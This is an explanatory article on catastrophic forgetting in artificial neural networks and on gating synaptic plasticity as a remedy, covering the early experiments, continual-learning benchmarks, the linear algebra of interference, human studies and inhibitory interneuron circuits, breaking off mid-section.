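# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks and the gating of synaptic plasticity as a remedy

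## How networks learn, and what it means to forget catastrophically

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when an artificial neural network learns something new. For example, a network that has learned to add one to any digit may get nearly all of those sums wrong after a few rounds of practice at adding two. Psychologists who used such networks to model memory encountered the problem at the end of the 1980s. It has since become a central difficulty in continual learning, the study of how machines can learn from a sequence of tasks or data while keeping their earlier abilities. People forget too, but usually gradually. One proposed reason is that brains restrict where and when their connections can change. A connection's capacity to change with experience is called its plasticity, and a mechanism that allows change in some places while blocking it in others is called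 a gate on plasticity.

### Weights, gradient descent and shuffled examples

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it and sends on a number that depends on the total. Every connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. A large positive weight lets one unit strongly excite another, and a negative weight lets one unit inhibit another. Weights correspond to the strengths of synapses, the junctions between neurons in a brain. An ordinary network stores what it has learned in its weights, so two networks with identical wiring can do quite different jobs if their weights differ.

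Training sets the weights by gradient descent. Take a network that should name handwritten digits. The training program feeds in a picture of a 7, compares the output with the right answer, and scores the mismatch as a single number, the loss. It then works out, for each weight separately, how much the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. This slope is the gradient, and every weight takes a small step against it:

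$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one sweep from the output back toward the input. The formula uses only the current picture, so the step is the same whether or not the weight was also helping the network recognize a 4.

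The omission does little harm so long as another 4 comes along soon. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explain why: some of the changes that different examples cause add up, others cancel, and over many small steps the weights come to reflect the whole collection. They make the point exact with a simpler learning rule, in which the weight between units $i$ and $j$ estimates the average product of their activities, $a_i a_j$:

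$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\,(a_i a_j - w_{ij})$$

If the learning rate $\varepsilon$ is 1, each new example replaces the previous estimate. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the weight becomes a running average over a long stretch of recent examples. That average is only as representative as the examples it covers, so programmers shuffle all their examples together before training to make every stretch a fair sample of the whole set.

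Their own demonstration used a network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They then taught it that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin facts alone, it learned them quickly but also began to treat the other animals, and to a lesser extent the plants, as swimmers that could not fly. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the older ones, it learned much more slowly, with almost no effect on what it already knew.

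Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, measured how much accuracy a network loses when its training examples are not shuffled. They gave a small network twenty versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the digits rotated by a fixed angle. When the network saw all the examples in random order, its average accuracy was 0.83 after one pass through the data and 0.89 after five. When it saw the angles one after another, its average accuracy was 0.53 after one pass per angle and 0.43 after five, so extra training on each angle made the overall result worse.

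### The discovery

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported the effect in 1989, in a network that did arithmetic. Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network and described its design in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989). It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. For a sum such as 1 + 3, twelve input units encoded each digit and four encoded the operation. Each digit activated three neighboring units, so 1 and 2 shared two active units while 1 and 4 shared none. The output units gave the tens and ones of the answer in the same code.

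McCloskey and Cohen trained this network on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it made no errors, then switched to the 17 "twos" facts. Accuracy on the ones dropped from 100% to 57% after a single pass through the twos, and to 30% after two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, reports that it fell to 20% within five passes and 1% after about ten, with no correct answers by the fifteenth. The network had enough capacity for both sets, because it could learn all the sums when the problems came in mixed order.

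They also used a network to repeat a memory experiment that psychologists had done with people. Participants learn a list of word pairs, such as *locomotive–dishtowel*, and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners, such as *locomotive–banana*. People who have fully learned the second list can still recall more than half of the first. According to McClelland and colleagues, the network had forgotten almost all of the first list before it got a single item of the second list right.

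A year later, Roger Ratcliff's *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990) reported much the same in a different family of models. Ratcliff tested networks on recognition, the task of telling studied items from new ones. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Unexpectedly, their ability to tell studied from unstudied items often got worse with more learning.

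Hetherington and Seidenberg doubted that the damage was as deep as it looked. Their replication reproduced the collapse (from 16 correct answers out of 16 to 8.6 after one pass and 2.8 after five, averaged over five runs). But when they brought the ones back, mixed with a new set of "threes", accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes. The network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, so some of the old learning had survived in the weights. The two argued that the collapse came from a rigid schedule of blocks, unlike any child's schooling. Their point about surviving traces is a good one, though French notes that later work found cases where the loss was not this shallow.

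Animals may sometimes forget catastrophically too. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. Relearning the 40-second duration took as long as if they had never learned it. Rats that had learned both durations together could switch between them quickly. This closely resembles how networks forget, although the lack of any speedup in relearning is indirect evidence that the old memory was gone.

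Behind all of this is what researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma: a learning system has to be sensitive to new input without being badly disrupted by it. A lookup table is perfectly stable, since a new entry leaves the old ones alone, but it can say nothing about a case that is not in the table. A network with shared weights generalizes to new cases, and French, following McCloskey and Cohen, traces the forgetting to exactly that sharing. One cannot simply remove the cause and keep the benefit. (A network can also fail on the other side, by gradually losing the ability to learn anything new. That is loss of plasticity, a separate problem from forgetting.)

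### Scoring forgetting

A fair score has to cover both the old tasks and the new one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed measures that are now common. Suppose there are $T$ tasks, and let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ just after the network finishes training on task $i$. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i} \qquad\qquad \text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

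Average accuracy is the network's mean accuracy across all tasks at the end of training. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, from right after the network learned each one to the end of training. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later tasks helped earlier ones. If we treat the ones and twos in the 1989 experiment as two tasks, and suppose the network ended with all its twos correct, its average accuracy is 0.5 and its backward transfer is −1, the worst possible. Forward transfer measures how much earlier learning helps on later tasks.

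Backward transfer can make a method look better than it is when considered alone. On the rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also tried a separate, much smaller network for every angle. Backward transfer was necessarily zero, because training on a new angle never changed the networks for the earlier ones. Yet average accuracy after one pass was only 0.56, compared with 0.83 for a single network trained on shuffled examples.

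The score also depends on what the network must infer at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish three settings. All three can be illustrated by splitting a standard collection of handwritten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and training the network on one pair at a time.

- In **task-incremental** learning, the network receives the picture together with the information that it belongs to, say, the 2-or-3 pair, and has only to choose between those two.
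- In **domain-incremental** learning, the network gets no such hint, but the question is the same for every pair: is this the even digit or the odd one?
- In **class-incremental** learning, again without a hint, the network must say which of the ten digits it sees.

Plain training on one pair of digits after another gives an accuracy of 84% in the task-incremental setting, 60% in the domain-incremental setting and 20% in the class-incremental setting. One would expect 20% from a network that can name only the two digits it saw most recently. Training on all ten digits together gives at least 98% in every setting.

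The hint about the pair is an example of a context signal, the information that tells a system which task or situation is current. Someone may supply it from outside, or the system may have to infer it from the input. A method that needs someone to supply the signal can perform very well in the task-incremental setting but cannot run in the other two.

### Three families of remedy

Van de Ven and colleagues ran many methods on the split digits. The table gives final accuracy in percent for a few of them.

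| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Replay of 100 stored examples per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Protecting important weights (elastic weight consolidation) | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Silencing a random set of units for each task | 99.1 | cannot run | cannot run |
| Separate small network for each task | 99.6 | cannot run | cannot run |
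| All tasks together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones, which restores some of the shuffling that sequential learning removes. Early researchers called it rehearsal. It works well in all three settings, but it requires a store of old data. In 1995, Anthony Robins avoided this requirement by feeding the trained network random inputs, recording its outputs, and using those pairs in place of the lost examples. French reports that this works, though less well than using the real examples. Modern versions train a second network to generate data that resemble the old data, but they can perform poorly when the data are complicated. One such generator reached 90% on the digits in the class-incremental setting but under 10% on a set of small color photographs, barely above plain sequential training.

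In a well-known proposal, McClelland and colleagues argue that the mammalian brain does something similar, using two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores a new experience quickly. It later reinstates the pattern in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and each reinstatement changes the synapses there a little, interleaved with the animal's other experiences. They assume that this replay happens during sleep as well as waking recall. Much of the support comes from brain damage. People who lose the hippocampus typically lose recent memories and keep remote ones. In two experiments, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of learning performed at chance, while rats with later damage did much better. It is hard to explain why older memories would survive better unless something had moved or changed in the meantime.

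Methods in the second family estimate how much each weight matters to the old tasks and make the important ones harder to change. The best-known example, elastic weight consolidation, does not need to store old examples. When the network is given the pair of digits it must choose between, the method performs nearly as well as training on all the tasks together. Without that information, it does little better than no remedy. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that this limit is fundamental. A network that has learned to tell 0 from 1, and then 2 from 3, has never had to tell 1 from 2, and preserving what it has learned does not teach it to do so.

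The third approach confines learning to part of the network, so that different tasks change different weights. The extreme case is a separate network for each task, which prevents forgetting entirely but also prevents tasks from sharing what is learned. Even so, most of the methods van de Ven and colleagues compared did worse than this. Milder versions go back to the early 1990s, when French trained networks so that each input activated only a few hidden units and two inputs seldom activated the same ones. This reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns. But McClelland and colleagues object that a network can apply what it has learned about one thing to another only if the two share units, which is a problem for any scheme that confines learning.

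Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, divide the field into four groups instead of these three, with a separate group for methods that change the direction of the gradient step. They also observe that the classical methods all assume that learning happens before a system goes into use and that what it learns is stored in the weights. Today's AI agents often keep notes and reusable skills outside the network, where new learning doesn't overwrite them. But large language models still forget when developers train their weights further.

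### Neurons, synapses and the parts that gate them

The main excitatory cells of the neocortex and hippocampus are pyramidal neurons, named for the shape of their cell bodies. A pyramidal neuron receives most of its input on its dendrites, fine extensions that form a tree of dendritic branches. If enough excitation arrives, the cell fires an action potential, or spike, which travels along a single long fiber to other neurons. The spike also travels back into the dendrites. Neuroscientists call this a backpropagating action potential, and its similarity in name to the backpropagation algorithm used to train neural networks is a coincidence.

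Inhibitory interneurons are mostly local cells that make their targets less likely to fire. Some contact the cell body, where they can silence the whole neuron. Others contact the dendrites and can affect one part of the dendritic tree more than the rest.

Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse, and long-term depression is a lasting decrease. McClelland and colleagues describe potentiation in the rodent hippocampus that lasts for days to weeks. In many forms of potentiation, the synapse strengthens when its input arrives at about the time the receiving cell is strongly active. The backpropagating spike is one of the signals that convey this activity to the synapse, so a cell that blocks the spike from entering a dendrite may also block learning there.

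### Two things a gate can close

The gating proposal is that a learner can keep its old abilities if it changes only the connections a new task should use and leaves fixed those that old tasks rely on. *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* (2023) describes the biological version, in which dendrites would let a neuron update the synapses that matter for a new task and leave its others unchanged.

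A gate can protect learned weights either by switching units off or by blocking changes to their weights. Suppose a network that reads digits has a unit that responds to closed loops, which helps it tell a 0 or an 8 from a 1, and the network must now learn letters. Activity gating switches the unit off for letters. Its weights then stay the same, because gradient descent does not change a silent unit's connections. But the network cannot use the loop detector for letters, though it would help with an O or a B, and the unit must be switched back on for digits. The gate therefore needs a correct context signal during recall as well as during learning. Plasticity gating leaves the unit on and only blocks changes to its weights. The network can then use the loop detector for letters without altering it, and the gate is needed only during learning.

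This second kind of gate is easy to build in software, since a programmer can set the learning rate of any weight to zero. It is less obvious how a neuron could do the same, because the inhibition that stops a synapse from changing might also block its signal. Wilmes, Sprekeler and Schreiber (2016), in *Inhibition as a Binary Switch for Excitatory Plasticity in Pyramidal Neurons*, used detailed computer models of single cells and found that inhibition on a dendrite could block the backpropagating spike in an all-or-none manner. Other models give less clear-cut results. In the simulations of *A dendritic disinhibitory circuit mechanism for pathway-specific gating* (2016), inhibiting a dendrite could turn potentiation into depression even when the firing rates on both sides of the synapse were held constant, so a synapse behind a "closed" gate might weaken instead of staying the same. *Dendrites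 help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* (2023) compares inhibition, dendritic excitability and the learning rate as gates in one model, and finds that only the learning rate could shut plasticity off completely.

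## Why new learning overwrites old, and what a gate can change

Only some weight changes damage an old task, and a gate helps only if it blocks those changes. They can be identified from the algebra of a single learning step.

### A learning step is a product of two vectors

Take one layer of a network, with a list of input signals $x$, a table of weights $w$ and a list of outputs $y = wx$. For a given training example, let $g$ be the list that holds the slope of the loss for each output. The slope for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is then $g_i$ times $x_j$, so the whole gradient step is

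$$\Delta w = -\eta\, g\, x^{\mathsf T}$$

where $g\,x^{\mathsf T}$ stands for the table with $g_i x_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Every weight changes by an output-side number times an input-side number. If an input is silent, none of the weights leading out of it change. If an output is already right, none of the weights leading into it change.

Now take two training examples and write their steps as $\Delta w_1 = u_1 v_1^{\mathsf T}$ and $\Delta w_2 = u_2 v_2^{\mathsf T}$, with $u$ on the output side and $v$ on the input side. To measure how far the two steps push the weights the same way, multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products. The sum splits into two factors:

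$$\langle \Delta w_1, \Delta w_2\rangle = (u_1\cdot u_2)\,(v_1\cdot v_2)$$

The dot between two lists means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. When the result is positive, a small step on the second example also lowers the loss on the first, which is generalization. When it is negative, the step raises the loss on the first example, which is interference. If either factor is zero, neither happens.

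In the 1989 arithmetic network, problems such as 3 + 1 and 3 + 2 activated mostly the same input units, but their answers, 4 and 5, required opposite values from some output units.

A gate can remove the interference by controlling either which neurons in a group change their responses or which inputs each neuron learns to weigh differently. Scott and Frank (2024), in *Beyond gradients*, call these the output and input sides and build a theory of learning in the brain on them. They suggest that different inhibitory cells might control the two sides, some through the firing of whole neurons and others through the dendrites.

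### Two weights and two tasks

The smallest useful example has two inputs, one output and two weights that start at 0. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and task B is to output −1 for (0.8, 0.6). With only one output, the tasks can't be separated on the output side, so any gate has to work on the inputs.

Training on A raises the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 0, because the second input is silent. The network then outputs 0.8 for B's input, which is 1.8 too high. The smallest change that corrects this is a multiple of B's input, −1.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.44, −1.08), and gradient descent finds this change. The first row of the table shows its effect on A. The other two rows show the result when a gate lets only one weight change during training on B.

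| Plastic during B | Weights after B | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights | (−0.44, −1.08) | −0.44 | −1 |
| Second weight only | (1, −3) | 1 | −1 |
| First weight only | (−1.25, 0) | −1.25 | −1 |

Each gate blocks half of the weights. One preserves task A completely, and the other damages it more than having no gate.

A single formula covers all three rows. Let $v$ be B's input with the frozen entries set to zero. Then

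$$\text{change in the answer to A} = (\text{correction that B needs}) \times \frac{v\cdot x_A}{v\cdot x_B}$$

With both weights plastic, the ratio is 0.8/1, and A's answer moves by −1.8 × 0.8 = −1.44. With only the second weight plastic, the numerator is 0, so A's answer does not move. With only the first plastic, the ratio is 0.8/0.64 = 1.25, and the answer moves by −2.25. The denominator matters because a gate leaves fewer weights for learning B, so those that remain plastic must change more.

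Because of this, even the good gate has drawbacks. The gated network ends up with larger weights, so it outputs −3 for the unfamiliar input (0, 1), where the ungated network outputs −1.08. It also learns B more slowly, needing 98 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 to bring its error below 0.05, while the ungated network needs 35. Both drawbacks grow as the tasks' inputs become more similar. If B's input were (0.96, 0.28), the second weight would have to go to −7.

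If B's input were (1, 0), the same as A's, no choice of weights could solve both tasks, because the network would have to produce two different outputs for one input. It can do that only with a context signal, which a plasticity gate that operates only during learning cannot supply.

Activity gating uses such a signal from the start. Suppose it silences the first input whenever the task is B. The network then sees (0, 0.6), and the second weight only needs to reach −1.67. The network can do both tasks with smaller weights than before. But if the gate stays open by mistake during a later test of B, the network outputs −0.2 instead of −1.

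### Protecting a direction instead of a weight

In the example, A depends on only one weight, but an old task usually depends a little on many. If A's input had been (0.6, 0.8), freezing either weight alone would not have protected it. Changing both weights in the proportion 0.8 to −0.6 would have left A's output unchanged, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. This fixed proportion is a direction in weight space. The weights can move in some directions without affecting an old task, even when changing any single weight would affect it.

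Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives an exact formula for a network whose earlier layers stay fixed while it trains only the last one. If the network had learned A perfectly, and training on B then changes its weights by $\Delta$, the loss on A rises by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_A\,\Delta$$

where $\Sigma_A$ is a table of how strongly each pair of input features is active together in task A. In the two-weight example the formula gives ½ × 1.44² = 1.04. A network that had never seen A would have a loss of 0.5, so training on B did more than erase A.

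The formula also implies that a gate can prevent forgetting entirely if it restricts weight changes to directions that A's inputs never activate. If the tasks need different weights along a direction that both activate, some loss is unavoidable. Both results assume that the features stay fixed. In deep networks that train every layer, the features drift, and Störk's predictions from the formula become much less accurate. A more general version, half the average squared change in the network's outputs on A's examples, holds for any network, but it nearly restates the definition of forgetting and is less useful for designing a gate.

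Scott and Frank turn the idea of protected directions into a learning rule, which they call coordinated eligibility. "Eligibility" here means the capacity of a connection to change. Their rule, leaving out a rescaling step, is

$$\Delta w \propto (P g)\,(Q x)^{\mathsf T}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are filters that delete chosen directions from the output side and the input side. The network decides what to delete by measuring surprise. It keeps a running average of recent inputs and compares each new input with it. If the angle between them is wide, the network treats the input as the start of a new task and deletes the old average from $Q$. Later learning can then no longer change how the network responds along that direction.

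They tested the rule on 80 associations, each between a random 100-number input and a random 20-number target. The network trained on each association in turn until its error had fallen from 1 to 0.05, without revisiting earlier ones. Two random inputs of that size overlap only slightly (their dot product is typically about 0.1 when each has length 1), so one new association does little harm to an old one, but the harm adds up. By the end, the network trained with plain gradient descent had completely forgotten the first association and had forgotten the others in proportion to their age. The network with coordinated eligibility forgot almost nothing.

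It had the same drawback as the gated network in the two-weight example. Its weights grew until they were as large as in the best joint solution to all 80 associations, and as they grew, its first guesses on new associations became worse than those of an untrained network. Plain gradient descent had the same problem to a lesser degree. Capacity is also limited, because each association uses up one of the 100 input directions. By the last association, only about a fifth of a new input's squared length lies in free directions, so the weights must change about 2.2 times as much as they would without a gate. After 100 associations, no free direction would remain.

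Another simulation separated tasks on the output side. The input never changed, but each of 80 tasks used a different set of random weights to read the network's 100 outputs. Deleting output directions again prevented nearly all the forgetting. The filters can also merge directions to spread learning. In one test, the inputs came in pairs that had previously shared a target. When the network learned something new about one input in a pair, it applied it to the other.

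Three reviewers raised fair objections to *Beyond gradients* in public comments. One pointed out that the theory's most general equation fits any weight update, so in that form the theory rules nothing out. Another asked whether a brain could recognize a new task by the angle of its input, and what would happen when more data for an old task arrived, since a deleted direction seems to stay deleted. The main tests also use only single-layer linear networks. An appendix repeats the separation tests in small nonlinear networks that learn from reward, and the gated versions again forget less, but for those tests the researchers worked out the protected directions in advance.

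### Two ways for tasks to be alike

So far the two tasks have been either unrelated or in direct conflict. Most real task sequences lie in between, where the overlap that causes forgetting can also help a learner with the next task. In *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, Hiratani (2024) worked out how much forgetting and how much help to expect.

In the model, each task uses one table to turn a few hidden variables into inputs and another to turn them into correct answers. The feature similarity $a$ is the correlation between the two tasks' input tables, and the readout similarity $b$ is the correlation between their answer tables. Both range from 0 to 1. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the second task is like driving where the road signs look the same as before but have unrelated meanings. If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the signs have the same meanings but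 are written in an unfamiliar script.

The network is a single layer of weights, trained to perfection on task 1 and then on task 2. Hiratani scales the errors so that an untrained network has an error of 1. Transfer is how much learning task 1 reduces the error on task 2 before the network trains on it. Retention is how far the error on task 1 remains below 1 after the network learns task 2. On both measures, 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than an untrained network, and a negative score is worse.

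Both results follow from simple reasoning. After task 1, the network finds task 2's inputs partly familiar and responds with $a$ times the old answer. The correct answer has a correlation of $b$ with the old one, so the squared error is $1 - 2ab + a^2$, and

$$\text{transfer} = a\,(2b - a)$$

Training on task 2 then removes a fraction $a^2$ of the network's old response to task 1's inputs and adds $a$ times the new answer. The response to task 1 becomes $(1-a^2)$ times the old answer plus $a$ times the new one, which gives

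$$\text{retention} = 1 - a^2\,(a^2 - 2ab + 1)$$

In the two-weight example, $a$ is 0.8 and the new answer is the opposite of the old, so the same arithmetic gives a response to A of 0.36 − 0.8 = −0.44.

Feature similarity is the kind that can cause forgetting. If the features are new ($a = 0$), retention is perfect whatever the answers are. If the features are familiar and the answers unrelated ($a = 1$, $b = 0$), transfer and retention are both −1. The network confidently gives the wrong answer to the familiar input, then loses the old answer as it learns the new one. For a fixed $b$, transfer is highest when $a = b$ and falls as $a$ increases further. With $b = 0.5$, it is 0.25 at $a = 0.5$ and zero at $a = 1$.

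When the answers are identical ($b = 1$), retention is lowest for tasks that are half alike, but is still 0.94. In this case Hiratani's formula matches a result in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024), which studied regression tasks in which the second is a random rotation of the first. The order of tasks can matter too. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025), which extends the linear model to longer sequences, describes an earlier experiment on image classification. The order with the longest total distance between neighboring tasks did better than a random order, and much better than placing similar tasks next to each other, which the researchers had expected to work best.

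Hiratani checked the predictions in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer that learned from handwritten digits. Shuffling some of the pixels lowered the feature similarity but did little harm. Changing the required code for each digit while keeping the pictures the same lowered the readout similarity, and transfer and retention both fell below zero. This should worry people who test their methods only on shuffled pixels, a common benchmark, because shuffling is the mild kind of change.

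### Activity gating trades transfer for retention

Suppose that a gate now silences a random set of inputs, chosen separately for each task, and leaves a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs active. Of the inputs active in task 2, only a fraction $\alpha$ were also active in task 1. The effective feature similarity therefore drops from $a$ to $\alpha a$, and Hiratani's formulas hold with $\alpha a$ in place of $a$.

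When the inputs are familiar but most of the answers are new ($a = 1$, $b = 0.2$), retention is −0.6 without a gate and 0.96 with a gate that leaves a fifth of the inputs active. But when the two tasks are identical, the same gate cuts transfer from 1 to 0.36, because the network has to relearn most of a task it already knew.

The similarity of the next task is usually unknown in advance. Averaged over all combinations of $a$ and $b$, the ungated network scores 0.17 on transfer and 0.72 on retention. With $\alpha = 0.75$ the averages are 0.19 and 0.85, so a mild gate improves both. Strengthening the gate beyond the mild range lowers transfer and raises retention, with averages of 0.09 and 0.99 at $\alpha = 0.2$.

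Hiratani avoids this by having the network find out how similar the tasks are. At the start of task 2, the network tries the new task with the old gate. Each input then keeps its old setting with a probability of one minus the error on this probe trial, or zero if the error is above one. If the error is small, the network keeps most of the old gate. If it is as large as an untrained network's, the network draws a new random gate. The gate is still a random set of inputs, but the probe error now supplies the context signal.

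The table gives transfer and then retention for four pairs of tasks, worked out from Hiratani's formulas with $\alpha = 0.2$.

| Pair of tasks | No gate | Random gate | Gate with probe trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical ($a = 1$, $b = 1$) | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Much alike ($a = 0.8$, $b = 0.8$) | 0.64 / 0.77 | 0.23 / 0.98 | 0.59 / 0.87 |
| Same inputs, mostly new answers ($a = 1$, $b = 0.2$) | −0.60 / −0.60 | 0.04 / 0.96 | 0.04 / 0.96 |
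| New inputs, same answers ($a = 0$, $b = 1$) | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 |

The probe recovers nearly all the possible transfer, and it somewhat reduces retention for tasks that are similar but not identical. It also improved transfer on the digits when the gate left few units active, especially for tasks with similar answers. The method assumes that the network can detect when a new task begins and receives feedback on the probe.

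Störk proposes a gate that makes a similar decision for each direction separately. It lets the new task share a direction with the old one when the two tasks agree about it, and closes the direction when they conflict. On a series of digit tasks with fixed features, the method reached an accuracy of about 0.98 with almost no forgetting and no stored examples. When tasks conflict, the network does not learn part of the new task until later. This delay is often better than forgetting, because the network can still learn the rest of the new task but cannot recover an erased memory.

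### Why a random plasticity gate changes nothing

Hiratani also tested a gate on plasticity alone. All inputs stayed active, but for each task only the weights from a random subset of them could change. This did not reduce forgetting, even though two tasks would seldom change the same weights. Transfer and retention were the same whatever fraction of the weights was plastic.

The ratio from the two-weight example explains why. Damage to the old task is proportional to $(v\cdot x_A)/(v\cdot x_B)$, where $v$ is the new input with the frozen entries set to zero. Suppose the layer has 1,000 inputs and the gate leaves a random 100 of them plastic. The numerator and denominator are now each summed over a tenth of the inputs, so both shrink to about a tenth and the ratio stays about the same. The 100 plastic weights must each change about ten times as much to learn the new task, so together they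 do about the same damage. With only two weights, a random gate can either protect task A or increase the damage, but with thousands of weights these chance differences average out.

The argument depends on the over-parameterized limit, in which the inputs far outnumber the hidden variables behind them. Even a small random sample of inputs then represents every hidden variable well, and the tasks overlap as much in the sample as they do across all the inputs. The formulas apply only if the sample of inputs whose weights can change is much larger than the number of hidden variables. Hiratani's tasks also spread each hidden variable evenly across all the inputs, so no group of weights belongs more to one task than to another. Hiratani therefore does not rule out that plasticity gating could help in other settings.

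The same model provides good evidence that a well-aimed restriction helps. One can penalize only the changes that would alter the network's response to task 1's inputs, instead of freezing random weights. In the two-weight example this gives (1, −3). In the full model it gives nearly perfect retention with no loss of transfer, as long as the inputs greatly outnumber the hidden variables and the two tasks do not have identical features. With 1,000 inputs and 10 hidden variables, there is ample room for this at $a = 0.9$ but very little at $a = 0.99$, where the directions in which the tasks differ have almost disappeared.

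A cruder penalty that pulls every weight back toward its old value produces no better transfer than random activity gating, and both follow the same formula. A strong pull also stops the network from learning its tasks properly. Silencing weak inputs regardless of the task changed neither measure, though it would save energy.

Elastic weight consolidation, which protects weights one by one, works less reliably in the model than protecting directions, because the old task depends a little on every weight. On the digits it did much better than the theory predicted, and Hiratani suspects the reason is that few hidden units were active at a time. This matters for the brain because an inhibitory cell could plausibly shut a synapse or a branch, but not a direction that runs through thousands of synapses. For a biological gate to protect an old task, the task has to depend on some synapses much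 more than on others, and the gate has to target those synapses.

### The same trade-off in people

People also seem to trade transfer against retention, at least over half an hour. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, taught 305 volunteers where six imaginary plants grow on a ring-shaped map, first in summer and then in winter. The winter location was always at a fixed angle from the summer one, for example 120° clockwise, so anyone who noticed the rule could work out the winter location from the summer one. After 120 trials, six new plants appeared without announcement. The angle stayed the same for some volunteers, shifted by 30° for others (the "near" group), and shifted by 180° for the rest (the "far" group). Finally, the volunteers had to place the original plants in winter without feedback.

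Holton and colleagues paired each volunteer with a small two-layer linear network that trained on the same sequence. The near networks adapted quickly to the new plants but applied the new rule to all the old plants when those returned. The far networks learned the new rule slowly, from scratch, and went back to the old rule without interference. The hidden layer represented the two sets of plants along the same directions in the near networks and along perpendicular directions in the far networks.

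These networks had a separate input unit for every plant, so the tasks shared no inputs, and a single layer of weights could not have transferred or forgotten anything. The overlap arose in the hidden layer during learning, because the near networks reused what they had already learned for a rule that was almost the same. Hiratani treats feature similarity as a fixed property of the tasks, but in a network with hidden layers it depends partly on how the network learns.

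The volunteers followed the same pattern in two separate samples, less starkly. The near group transferred more than the far group and more often misapplied the new rule to the old plants. (This measure counts how often someone uses the wrong rule, and not how far off the answer is. A near volunteer who does so misses by only 30°.)

Not everyone in the near group forgot. Of those who had learned the second rule, 47.5% carried it over to the old plants, and Holton and colleagues call them lumpers. The rest, the splitters, went back to the first rule. When the new plants were introduced, accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 for lumpers and 0.21 for splitters. Lumpers were also better at placing a plant whose winter location they had never been told (0.81 against 0.69). Splitters were better at remembering the summer locations, which follow no rule, and at recalling whether a plant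 had appeared early or late in the session (90% against 76%). Since each group was better at something, a difference in effort does not easily explain the results.

Networks that started with small weights compressed the plants into a few shared directions and behaved like lumpers, while those that started with large weights kept the plants apart and behaved like splitters. Simulated networks with replay, elastic weight consolidation or separate modules did not match the splitters as well as the networks that started with large weights.

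So the splitters may have avoided interference by memorizing each plant, which would explain why they generalized poorly. The study recorded no brain activity and sorted people by a single task, so it cannot show whether they used anything like a gate or whether the same people would be splitters on another day. Holton and colleagues do cite a study in which mice whose neural activity separated tasks more cleanly suffered less interference. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* compared people with a network on pairs of tasks. Two tasks built on the same dimensions helped each other when their structure matched, and unrelated dimensions did no harm, but similar dimensions that were not identical caused interference in both the network and the human brain.

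## Disinhibition: how inhibitory neurons open and close plasticity

A short chain of inhibitory neurons is the best-studied candidate for a gate on plasticity in the brain. The dendrites of a pyramidal cell usually receive enough inhibition to limit how much their synapses can strengthen. If other inhibitory cells silence the neurons that supply this inhibition, the dendrites respond more strongly, and synapses active at that moment can strengthen. Neuroscientists call this release disinhibition.

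### The circuit, step by step

Three kinds of interneuron matter here, each named after a protein or peptide it makes. Somatostatin (SST) cells inhibit mainly the outer dendrites of pyramidal cells. Parvalbumin (PV) cells inhibit mainly the region around the cell body. Vasoactive intestinal peptide (VIP) cells inhibit other interneurons, especially SST cells and to a lesser extent PV cells. All three release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter.

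When an excitatory signal reaches a synapse on an outer dendrite, the sending neuron releases glutamate, which opens one set of channels and raises the dendrite's voltage slightly. Glutamate also binds to a second set, the NMDA receptors, but at low voltage a magnesium ion blocks their pores. If the SST cells are firing, their inhibition keeps the voltage low, so little calcium enters and the synapse does not strengthen.

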